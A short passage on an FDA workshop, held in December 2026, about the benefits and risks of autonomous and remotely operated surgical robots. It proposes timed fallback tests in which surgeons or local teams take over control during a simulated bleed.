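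The FDA took up the missing subjects at a public workshop on 2 and 3 December 2026. *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (FDA, 2026) invited manufacturers, healthcare providers and patients to share experience that would help the agency weigh the benefits and risks. The programme also included terminology, technical questions and future policy, according to Medmarc. The FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*. Guidance on surgical robots is among its priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

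A workshop doesn't set requirements, so the FDA still has to decide what evidence to ask for. It could usefully require a timed test of the fallback. For an autonomous robot, the company would interrupt a supervising surgeon and measure how long she took to control a simulated bleed. For a remotely operated robot, it would cut the connection without warning the local team and measure how long they took to do the same. The tests would need to include staff who were new to the robot, because the company's own experts would probably be faster than the people who will use it.
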